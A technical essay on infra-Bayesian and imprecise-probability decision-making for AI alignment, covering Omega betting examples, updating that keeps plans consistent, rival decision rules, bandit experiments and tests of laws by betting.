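An opponent that can't set any bits can still do harm by choosing which bet to offer. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) describes a Bayesian bettor called Bob who faces Omega, a powerful predictor. There are two yes-or-no questions, and each of the four combinations of answers has probability 1/4. Omega chooses which question to ask, and Bob can answer or refuse to bet. If he answers, he gains $1.10 if right and loses $1 if wrong.

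Each question looks like a good bet by itself, with an expected gain of 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05. But suppose Bob would answer "yes" to either. Both answers are right with probability 1/4, and otherwise Omega can ask a question that he gets wrong. His expected payoff is then

  1/4 × 1.1 − 3/4 × 1 = −$0.475.

Gelb calls this a Dutch book, a series of bets that look fair but together guarantee a loss. Bob still wins a single round a quarter of the time, but over 100 independent rounds his expected loss is $47.50 with a standard deviation of about $9, so he has almost no chance of making a profit.

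Gelb's infra-Bayesian bettor, Ingrid, knows as much about the answers as Bob does but makes no assumption about how the question is chosen. Her credal set contains every joint distribution of the two answers and the chosen question in which each of the four combinations of answers has probability 1/4. Like the copy rule, the set fixes one feature of the world and leaves another free. For every pair of answers she might plan to give, her expected payoff is negative under some distribution in the set. Refusing is worth $0 under every distribution, so she refuses.

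Ingrid could do better by choosing her answers with a coin toss that Omega can't predict. She would be right half the time whichever question Omega chose, and would gain $0.05 a round. But Diffractor and Vanessa define their agents' policies as deterministic, because having a private source of randomness is itself an assumption about the environment, and the random number generator might be biased, insecure or missing.

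A Bayesian Bob, with a single joint distribution over the correct answers and Omega's choice of question, would not refuse to bet if he assumed that his own answer affects neither. Whichever question Omega asked, either "yes" or "no" would have a probability of at least 1/2 given that Omega asked it, so betting on the likelier answer would have an expected gain of at least $0.05.

Bob can refuse if he lets Omega's choice depend on how he would answer. Gelb describes this as giving up a normal assumption about causality and postulating an odd causal structure. It seems less odd once Bob believes Omega can predict him, because the hypothesis "Omega asks a question that I would get wrong, if there is one" does not require his answer to change any facts. A Bayesian who holds this hypothesis and compares whole policies in advance also arrives at −$0.475 and refuses.

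Bob would have difficulty covering all the other ways Omega might choose, because he would need a hypothesis for each and a prior over them, whereas Ingrid's set includes them all from the start. Gelb adds that Bob's hypotheses can't include a perfect model of an Omega that models him perfectly, since that model would contain a perfect model of Bob himself.

A commenter on Gelb's post doubts that learners need such exact models. In the commenter's example, a learner has two hypotheses about a function that takes a graph and returns a number. Under the first, the number is the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to one another. Under the second, it is the size of the largest group with no connections between its points. Both sizes are hard to compute in general, but the learner can distinguish the hypotheses with one query, a graph of n points that are all connected,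 for which the first gives n and the second gives 1. Someone replied that such cases are contrived, and that a hypothesis class broad enough to include an exact description of the universe would be infeasible to learn. So the Omega bet shows that Bob needs hypotheses about how others respond to his policy, but it doesn't show that every Bayesian must take the bet.

### Keeping to a plan

So far the agent has made one decision at a time. If it plans ahead, it has to update its set when it observes something. The obvious method is to apply Bayes' rule to each member separately, as the IDM does with its priors, but under maximin this can make the agent abandon a good plan.

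Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with two environments. In both, the agent sees the toss of a fair coin and then says "heads" or "tails".

- In COPY, the reward is 1 if the agent names the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, the reward after tails is always 0.5. After heads, saying "tails" earns 1 and saying "heads" earns 0.

The agent does not know which environment it is in and assigns them no probabilities. Saying "tails" after tails helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS, which leaves two plans worth comparing:

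| Plan | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The maximin plan is always to say "tails". Suppose the coin lands heads, which both environments gave a probability of 1/2. Updating each environment separately then excludes neither. Saying "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both options now have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. It would accept a bonus of 0.01 for saying "heads". Before the toss, it would have rejected the same offer, because naming the side that came up would have had a worst case of only 0.255 even with the bonus.

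This update discards the reward the agent would have received after tails. Under the plan, tails contributed 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the expected reward in COPY, but only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The reward after tails can therefore make up for a low reward after heads in COPY, but is too small to do so in REVERSE HEADS.

Infra-Bayesian updating keeps these amounts. Each member of the set has a scaled probability distribution and an offset, which is a fixed amount of value. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the rule as

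  (λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

Here μ is the distribution, λ its scale, b the offset and g the reward. L is 1 on histories that agree with the observation and 0 on the others. The distribution loses the histories that did not occur, and their expected reward moves into the offset. After heads, both environments have a scale of 0.5, COPY has an offset of 0.5 and REVERSE HEADS one of 0.25:

| After heads, the agent says | Value in COPY | Value in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
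|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

These are the values of the original plans, so the agent still says "tails". A last step rescales the values so that constant rewards of 0 and 1 are worth 0 and 1 respectively, which does not affect the ranking. If the set had only one member, the offset would be the same for every option and the rule would reduce to Bayes' rule.

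The repair requires the agent to track what it would have done on branches that never happened. For example, if it had planned to say "heads" after tails, the offsets would be 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, and the better choice after heads would be "heads".

Some credal sets don't need the repair. If nature could pick the worse environment separately on each branch, both plans would have had a worst case of 0.25 from the start, and the agent would have been indifferent both before and after the toss. The copy rule works this way because it limits each bit separately and lets nature choose again after every history. The conflict can arise when a single member of the set has to apply to the whole sequence, as each of the IDM's priors does. It can also arise in a weighted combination of laws, which is one reason infra-Bayesianism needs objects more general than credal sets.

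### Rules other than maximin

Someone who thinks that one member of the set is the true distribution need not prepare for the worst one. Statisticians and philosophers have proposed several other rules for such sets:

- **E-admissibility**, which Levi proposed, allows any option that has the highest expected value under at least one member.
- **Maximality**, which Walley favoured, allows any option unless some single alternative has a higher expected value under every member.
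- **Minimax regret** looks at how far each option could fall short of the best option under the same member, and chooses the one with the smallest possible shortfall.
- **The Hurwicz rule** takes a weighted average of each option's worst and best expected values.

After ten matching pairs, the IDM puts the probability that the next pair matches between 10/12 and 1, so the expected gain from buying the $0.90 ticket ranges from about −$0.07 to $0.10. Maximin therefore favors refusing the ticket. Minimax regret favors buying it, because the largest expected loss from buying is about $0.07, while the largest expected gain forgone by refusing is $0.10. E-admissibility and maximality allow either choice.

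Under the copy rule, different decision rules can lead to opposite choices about the ticket on the first bit. The ticket's expected gain runs from −$0.40 to $0.60, so an agent using minimax regret buys it, while one using maximin always refuses. An agent using the Hurwicz rule buys it if the worst case has a weight below 0.6.

E-admissibility and maximality differ if the agent is also offered a ticket that pays $1 if the first bit is a 0, again for $0.40, and can buy at most one of the two tickets. If the probability of a 1 is p, the tickets have expected gains of p − 0.4 and 0.6 − p. At least one of these is $0.10 or more for every p, so refusing is not the best option under any member of the set and is not E-admissible. Refusing is still maximal, because neither ticket beats it for every p. Maximin picks refusing if the agent can't randomise. An agent that can toss a private coin to choose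 a ticket gains $0.10 on average whatever p is.

E-admissibility and maximality are easiest to defend when the members of the set are candidates for one truth, because an option that is best under some member may then be the best option. When the members are behaviours that nature may switch between, an option that is best under one of them is not guaranteed to do well if nature uses another. The regret bounds for learners of laws compare the agent's performance with the maximin value, so they do not automatically apply to agents that follow a different rule. E-admissibility and maximality do not always select a single option either, so an agent that uses them needs a way to break ties.

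### Bettors on a steady coin

De Pretis and colleagues compared many of these rules in simulations presented in 2024. In each game, a player saw four tosses of a coin. For the fifth toss, the player could buy a bet on heads at a random price between 0 and 1, buy a bet on tails at 1 minus that price, or abstain. The coins landed heads with probability 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Every type of player faced the same tosses and prices in 1,000 tests of 1,000 games for each coin, or five million games in all. Players remembered earlier games in the same test.

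The baseline was a Bayesian with a uniform prior on the coin's bias. The talk describes the rival players' belief model in terms of exact confidence intervals, the kind evidential probability would use, but its list of players gives them two opposed priors, one expecting heads 1 per cent of the time and the other 99 per cent. The rival players all had the same beliefs and differed only in their decision rule.

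The scores below are averages over the five coins, with 100 as the maximum. A player scored well by seldom abstaining and by betting on heads about as often as the coin landed heads.

| Player | After 250 games | After 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with a uniform prior | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Best imprecise players | 96.9 | 98.8 |
| Minimax regret | 93.9 | 97.7 |
| Hurwicz, weight 0.75 on the worst case | 91.9 | 97.0 |
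| Maximin | 84.4 | 94.2 |

The best imprecise players used E-admissibility or a Hurwicz rule with a weight of 0.5 or 0.25 on the worst case. The score penalises abstaining, so it was bound to disadvantage maximin, which abstains whenever the price falls inside its interval. But the Bayesian also made the highest average profit and the maximin player the lowest. De Pretis and colleagues conclude that the supposed advantages of imprecise beliefs come with a practical drawback, at least in this problem.

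Much of this loss comes from the priors. Each of the two extreme priors counts for as much as 100 tosses, so after 250 games, or 1,250 tosses, the interval is still about 0.07 wide. An IDM user with s = 2 reaches that width after 26 tosses. De Pretis and colleagues acknowledge that priors closer together would have helped, although they would have been a poorer model of ignorance. The coins were also ideal for the baseline, because their biases never changed and nobody set the outcomes. The simulations therefore measure the loss from being cautious about a steady source, but they don't test how much caution would help against a hostile one.

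### Infra-Bayesian agents with traps

Aryal and colleagues tested the other construction in May 2026 with what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no lasting state. They first gave it a single distribution in four ordinary two-armed bandits, where its choices exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent, as expected.

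In the next experiment, arm 1 gave a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4, compared with 0.3 for arm 1. Its regret, measured here against the better arm, is at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per round, while an agent that always chooses arm 1 can have a regret of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

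The classical agents in this comparison were each certain of one corner of the permitted range, so some chose arm 1. Aryal and colleagues point out that a uniform prior would also have led to arm 2. The result shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on its prior, but not that the infra-Bayesian agent does better than a Bayesian with a sensible prior. The infra-Bayesian agent also learned nothing, and would have kept choosing arm 2 however often arm 1 gave the higher reward.

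They also tested a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in an opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. A transparent box always holds $1. If the predictor has accuracy α, taking only the opaque box is worth 10α on average and taking both is worth 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly at every accuracy, but it already knew the payoffs and the accuracy, so the experiment tested its ability to calculate, not to learn.

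The last experiment is the most informative. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents did not know which was which. In a "risky" world, the better arm could also produce a catastrophe worth −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm was better, but assigned none to whether the world was risky. The baselines were Bayesian agents that gave the risky world a prior probability of 0.99 or 0.01. The table shows those that always chose the arm with the highest expected value:

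| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Bayesian agents that used Thompson sampling, which acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from the current beliefs, did little better with the wrong prior. Their catastrophe rate was 64.5 per cent and their median regret was 595.2.

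The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior for the risky world, without having to choose one. The drawback is that in mostly safe worlds it avoided the better arm almost every time. The medians don't reflect the rare risky worlds, but accounting for these would not reverse the comparison. The largest reported regret is about 960, so a risky world in one run out of 100 would add at most about 10 to the Bayesian's average regret, leaving it well below 40.

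The wrong prior was also extremely wrong, giving the risky world a probability of only 0.01. The reported numbers fit runs of 100 rounds with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. If a Bayesian gives the risky world probability q, those figures make the better arm worth 0.7 − 10q and the safe arm worth 0.3. A Bayesian who knows which arm is better therefore avoids it when q is above 0.04. A prior of 0.05 would have been almost as wrong as 0.01, but would have led to caution. The advantage of acting on the set is that the agent does not need to know this threshold. The experiment does not show that Bayesian agents in general pull trapped arms.

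### How much pessimism is justified

The safe worlds in the last experiment illustrate the most common complaint about infra-Bayesianism, that it is too pessimistic. In the online discussion *Is Infra-Bayesianism Applicable to Value Learning?*, one participant expects unmodelled influences to bring some good luck as well as bad, and does not assume that everything outside one's control will turn out as badly as possible.

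Kosoy replies that the theory assumes the worst only about what is unknowable, not about everything unknown. The agent has a prior over many laws, some of which limit how bad things can get. If a law that caps the frequency of disasters is true, the agent can learn to rely on it, as the learner that bought tickets on the first bit did with the law "at least 0.5". Calculating an average case instead would require the kind of prior that Kosoy calls dogmatic.

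"Unknowable" here has to mean unknowable with the laws on the agent's list, so the strength of the reply depends on which laws the list includes. A steady 0.6 coin is easy to learn about, but an agent with only the copy rule and the trivial law will refuse the ticket forever.

Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, doubts that a list of simple laws is enough. One example is a sequence with a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by any square larger than 1) and a 0 everywhere else, so every fourth bit is a 0. A classical learner can have low regret on every sequence that a finite-state machine produces and still guess this whole sequence wrong, because no such machine would produce it for long.

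An infra-Bayesian agent with the law "every fourth bit is a 0" does better, as Matolcsi explains in *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism* (2023). In the long run, it must guess at least about a quarter of the bits correctly, though not necessarily the ones the law covers. It may guess 1 every time, which is right at about 61 per cent of positions but wrong at every fourth one. Matolcsi would have preferred a proof that the agent learns to predict every fourth bit. Kosoy considers overall success more important, and notes that wrong guesses at some positions might make other bits easier to guess.

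The same thing can happen with the tickets. The copy rule guarantees a gain of $0.10 a round from the $0.90 ticket. If the agent also receives unexplained gifts averaging $0.20 a round, it could refuse every ticket and still earn twice what the rule guarantees, so its regret would be negative. In Matolcsi's version, an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand, but it then has so much unexplained good luck that it can touch the stove and still satisfy its regret bound.

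An obvious remedy is to add laws that say unexplained events are not too bad on average, but Matolcsi finds no satisfactory way to state them. If the average is over a fixed number of rounds, a source with longer and longer runs of good and bad events violates every such law. If it is over the agent's lifetime, the law has to refer to how long the agent will live, and such laws can be impossible to test without losing too much. For instance, one might say that the stove burns the agent for half its life and turns things to gold after that. Matolcsi concludes that the agent probably needs a broad collection of very detailed laws, and doubts that a realistic agent could hold one.

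Kosoy answered in the comments that a natural learning algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made it worth exploring, much as early chemists did things that looked foolish at the time. Matolcsi replied that the agent in the example had finished exploring. Kosoy then looked for a stricter requirement than low regret that would rule out touching the stove, but the first proposal had a problem, because two laws can hold at once without any policy being optimal for both. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with enough hypotheses may have to keep testing the stove occasionally, because some benefit from touching it always remains possible.

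Kosoy's main evidence that a rich collection of laws can be tractable is that simple algorithms such as deep learning work in many domains, which suggests that some rich but tractable prior exists. This is an argument by analogy, since deep learning does not come with guarantees of this kind. The efficient algorithm for robust linear bandits is more direct evidence, but it covers one narrow class of laws, and small extensions make the problem NP-hard.

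One way to avoid pessimism is to assume nothing about the environment and compete with the best of a given collection of strategies. Kosoy and Pathak point out that in bandit problems the regret of this method grows with the square root of the number of strategies, so it is hopeless for large collections. In reinforcement learning, it usually needs an impractical amount of data.

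## Checking a set against observations and repairing it

A credal set built from data can be wrong without any visible sign, because its width reflects a shortage of observations, not doubt about the sampling model. Observations can contradict a partial law only where the law constrains something, so the two kinds of set need different checks.

### Runs that double in length

Suppose a sequence starts with a single 1, followed by two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, each run twice as long as the last. By the end of the run of 512, there have been 1,023 outcomes, and 682 of them are 0s. With s = 2, the IDM's probability that the next outcome is a 0 lies between

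  682/1,025 ≈ 0.665 and 684/1,025 ≈ 0.667.

The next 1,024 outcomes are all 1s. A maximin agent that can spend $0.60 on a ticket that pays $1 if the outcome is 0 buys the next 112 tickets and loses $67.20 before its lower probability of a 0 drops below 0.60. By the end of the run, the IDM gives another 1 a probability of 0.666 to 0.667. The next 2,048 outcomes are all 0s.

The interval is only 0.002 wide after the run of 512 because its width depends on N and s alone. The 95 per cent interval from Hoeffding's inequality is wider, at 0.62 to 0.71, but is no more useful as a warning.

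### A test of exchangeability

The problem shows up in the order of the outcomes, which the counts ignore. *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (Saha and Ramdas, 2023) explains a general method called testing by betting. A bettor starts with $1, never borrows, and plays a game that offers no expected profit if the hypothesis is true. If the bettor becomes rich, that is evidence against the hypothesis.

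To see how strong the evidence is, suppose the bettor stops as soon as the stake reaches $20. If the hypothesis is true, the expected stake is at most $1, so the probability of ever reaching $20 is at most 1/20. This bound is Ville's inequality, from 1939. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Ville called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin, because a gambler with one unit of money has little chance of winning a casino's entire capital.

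For exchangeability, Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, use the ratio

  R = (average probability of the sequence under Markov chains) / (highest probability that any single coin gives it).

The average uses weights chosen in advance and covers all Markov chains in which the next bit depends only on the current one. The first 31 outcomes of the doubling runs contain 21 ones and 10 zeros. The best-fitting coin gives this sequence a probability of (21/31)^21 × (10/31)^10, or about 3.4 × 10^(−9). But 26 of the 30 transitions repeat the previous bit, and many Markov chains give such a sequence a much higher probability. The average over all the chains is about 2.1 × 10^(−7), so R is about 62.

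| Outcomes observed | R |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.9 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 31 | 62 |
| 63 | 170 million |
| 1,023 | More than 10^250 |

An analyst who rejects exchangeability when R reaches 20 would do so at the 27th outcome, long before the run of 512.

To see why this cut-off is safe, suppose the bits come from a coin with bias p. Dividing the Markov average by the probability under that coin gives a bettor's capital in a fair game. R divides by the highest probability under any coin, so it never exceeds this capital, and Ville's inequality applies to it too. An exchangeable sequence behaves like tosses of a coin chosen at random, so the same limit of 1/20 holds for every exchangeable source.

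R is not itself the stake of someone who bets on one bit at a time. Ramdas and colleagues prove that such a bettor can't test exchangeability. After any mixed history, the coin could still have a bias arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. The rules forbid any bet with an expected profit under the hypothesis, and a bet that could win on a 1 would have one if the coin nearly always landed on 1. A bet that could win on a 0 is ruled out in the same way, so no useful bet remains.

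Saha and Ramdas avoid this by taking the outcomes two at a time. When a pair contains a 0 and a 1, the bettor is told so and bets on their order. Exchangeability implies even odds for this bet. In the doubling runs, only the pairs where one run ends and another begins contain both symbols. The stake can at most double on each of these, so it can't reach $20 before the 64th outcome. In conformal tests, which *Betting on Moments* (2026) describes, the bettor instead bets on the p-values from conformal prediction and ignores the rest of the record.

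No test detects every departure from exchangeability. If only the first toss comes from a different coin, later tosses can't reveal it. R also misses the sequence 00110011…, because each symbol is followed by a 0 and a 1 equally often. A version that uses the previous two bits would detect this pattern, and Ramdas and colleagues show how to average such tests over all memory lengths.

A large R counts against the IDM, conformal sets, and confidence sets that assume i.i.d. data. It also counts against a contaminated prior, since contaminating the prior leaves the sampling model unchanged. But a 95 per cent region that misses the true distribution doesn't show that any assumption was false, because the method allows for such misses.

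### Betting against a law

A single 01 or 10 refutes the copy rule, even after a million matches, because the rule gives every mismatch an upper probability of 0. If mismatches could be recording errors, a softer law may be more useful, in which each second bit repeats the first with probability at least 0.99, whatever bits came before. Like the noisy-sensor law in Kosoy's paper on forecasting, this law sets a minimum probability at every step. It amounts to contaminating the distribution of each second bit with ε = 0.01.

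Contaminating the whole sequence just once would not work. Mixing the strict rule (weight 0.99) with the trivial law (weight 0.01) also gives the first match a lower probability of 0.99. But after one mismatch, only the trivial law remains, so the lower probability of every later match is 0.

To test the softened law, a bettor can bet that 5 per cent of copies fail. Each result multiplies the stake by its probability under that guess, divided by its probability if copies fail exactly 1 per cent of the time:

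- After a mismatch, the factor is 0.05/0.01 = 5.
- After a match, it is 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96.

Five mismatches in 100 pairs therefore turn $1 into

  5^5 × (0.95/0.99)^95 ≈ 3,125 × 0.0199 ≈ $62.

If the law is true, the stake ever grows this large with probability at most 1/62, or 0.016. (That R was also about 62 after 31 outcomes is a coincidence.)

The limit holds even if nature adapts. Let q be the probability that the next copy fails, given everything that has happened so far. The expected factor is

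  5q + (0.95/0.99)(1 − q),

which equals 1 when q = 0.01 and is smaller when q is smaller. Nature may choose q after seeing the earlier pairs, the new first bit and the bettor's stake. But as long as it obeys the law, it can't give the bettor an expected profit. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) makes the same point about a related test, for which "no independence is required". The argument also works for every distribution the law permits, and *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) confirms that the limit then covers all of them simultaneously.

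The bettor must choose the 5 per cent in advance, or base it only on earlier pairs. A guess of 2 per cent would have turned $1 into about $12, and a guess of 50 per cent would have lost almost everything. Someone unsure whether to use 2 or 5 per cent can put half the dollar on each, which would have yielded about $37 and is just as valid.

An analyst who had planned to examine exactly 100 pairs could report stronger evidence, because if the law is true, the probability of five or more mismatches is at most 0.0034. The betting limit is weaker because it holds even if the analyst checks after every pair and stops at any time.

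A long record of matches can make a later change harder to detect. After 1,000 matches, the bettor has so little left that it would take 28 mismatches in a row to reach $20. If the analyst instead divides the dollar equally among 1,000 bettors who start at different times, one of them at pair 1,001, seven mismatches in a row are enough to reach $20.

Which pairs the bettor bets on also matters. Suppose copies fail only among every tenth pair, at a rate of 5 per cent. The law is then false, but the overall failure rate is only 0.5 per cent. Someone who bets on every pair loses money, while someone who bets only on every tenth pair wins in the long run.

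A contaminated source also needs this kind of test if the contamination can vary from one observation to the next, because its members then only set bounds on each probability. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) develops sequential tests for contaminated hypotheses. With no contamination (ε = 0) and a single distribution for each hypothesis, these tests reduce to the standard comparison of two distributions.

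### Laws that are too wide or too narrow

No test can show that the part a law leaves free follows no law. Suppose the first bits of the pairs follow the doubling runs, and the second bit of each pair copies the first. The copy rule never fails, but it leaves the first bits open, even though a one-line description would determine them completely.

Every sequence passes De Cooman and De Bock's betting test for the interval from 0 to 1, because no bettor can gain against that interval. They also prove that widening a forecast never makes a sequence fail. The interval from 0 to 1 is the only constant interval for which the doubling runs and the alternating sequence 01010101… pass. An interval may therefore survive every test only because it excludes nothing.

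A law that is too wide can instead make an agent miss gains, because adding distributions to a set never raises the worst-case expectation. Suppose that 95 per cent of pairs match, but the agent relies on the law "at least 0.85". It refuses the $0.90 ticket on a match and misses an average gain of $0.05 a round, and more data will not refute the law because the true rate satisfies it.

A law that is too narrow can make the agent overvalue a bet. If 85 per cent of pairs match and the law is "at least 0.95", the agent buys the ticket expecting to gain at least $0.05, but loses $0.05 on average. The data do help in this case, because a bettor who guesses that 15 per cent of copies fail will typically reach $20 after 40 to 50 pairs, when the agent has lost a little over $2.

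The error can last much longer if the law makes an option look worse than it is. In a bandit problem, the agent sees only the outcomes of the arm it plays, so it may never try the arm that would prove the law wrong.

Kosoy and Pathak's learner also starts with a guess that is too narrow and then widens it, but the narrow start does little harm as long as the true law is among the learner's hypotheses.

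### Choosing a repair

An obvious repair for the doubling runs is to widen the interval. If we start Walley and Fine's estimator at outcome 100 and take the highest share of 0s as well as the lowest, the interval for the probability of a 0 after the run of 512 is 0.33 to 0.67. This interval suits someone who cares only about long-run totals, but it is useless for predicting the next run. Even a source that could adjust its probabilities within the interval in response to past outcomes would produce 1,024 ones in a row with probability below 10^(−170).

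Changing the sampling model works better. An analyst can apply the IDM separately to the outcomes that follow a 0 and those that follow a 1. At the end of the run of 512, this gives another 0 a probability of 0.991 to 0.994, which is badly wrong. But after the first 1, it gives another 1 a probability of 0.980 to 0.985 and is right for the rest of the run. The agent that lost $67.20 would now lose $0.60. The new model still can't predict when a run will end, because it doesn't account for how long the run has lasted.

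To soften a law, the analyst must choose a new limit. The bettor who guessed 5 per cent can bet against several candidate limits at once. After five mismatches in 100 pairs, the stake is $62 against "at least 0.99" but only $13 against "at least 0.985". With a cut-off of $20, the analyst would reject the first law and could keep the second. This change lowers the guaranteed gain on a $0.90 ticket from $0.09 to $0.085. Softening the law to "at least 0.9" would be safer but leave no guaranteed gain.

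Before softening anything, it helps to check where the mismatches occurred. If they were in pairs 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, a better law might require opposite bits in every twentieth pair and copying in all the others. The analyst found this pattern in the first 100 pairs, so it needs testing on new ones. A bettor who stakes everything on mismatches in pairs 120 and 140 multiplies the stake by 1/0.015, or about 67, each time the pattern holds. Two successes would be overwhelming evidence against a copying probability of at least 0.985.

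If a law is true but an agent relying on it gets too little reward, the agent needs an additional law. In Kosoy's traffic example, the law constrains the total but not the split between beach and cinema trips, so the agent guards against splits that may never occur. If the split turned out to be regular, a second law could describe it without changing the first.

Adding a law can increase an agent's gains. Suppose the first bits follow the doubling runs, and each round offers a $0.40 ticket that pays $1 if the first bit is a 1. Over 2,047 pairs, an agent with only the copy rule buys no tickets and misses a possible gain of $819. If it adds the law "each first bit repeats the previous one with probability at least 0.9", it buys a ticket whenever the previous first bit was a 1 and gains $813.40.

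The added law is strictly false, since the first bit is certain to change at the end of each run. A bettor who knew the pattern could multiply their stake by 10 at every change. The agent can still benefit from the law while it looks for a better one, and the copy rule remains valid even if the agent later changes or drops the added law.
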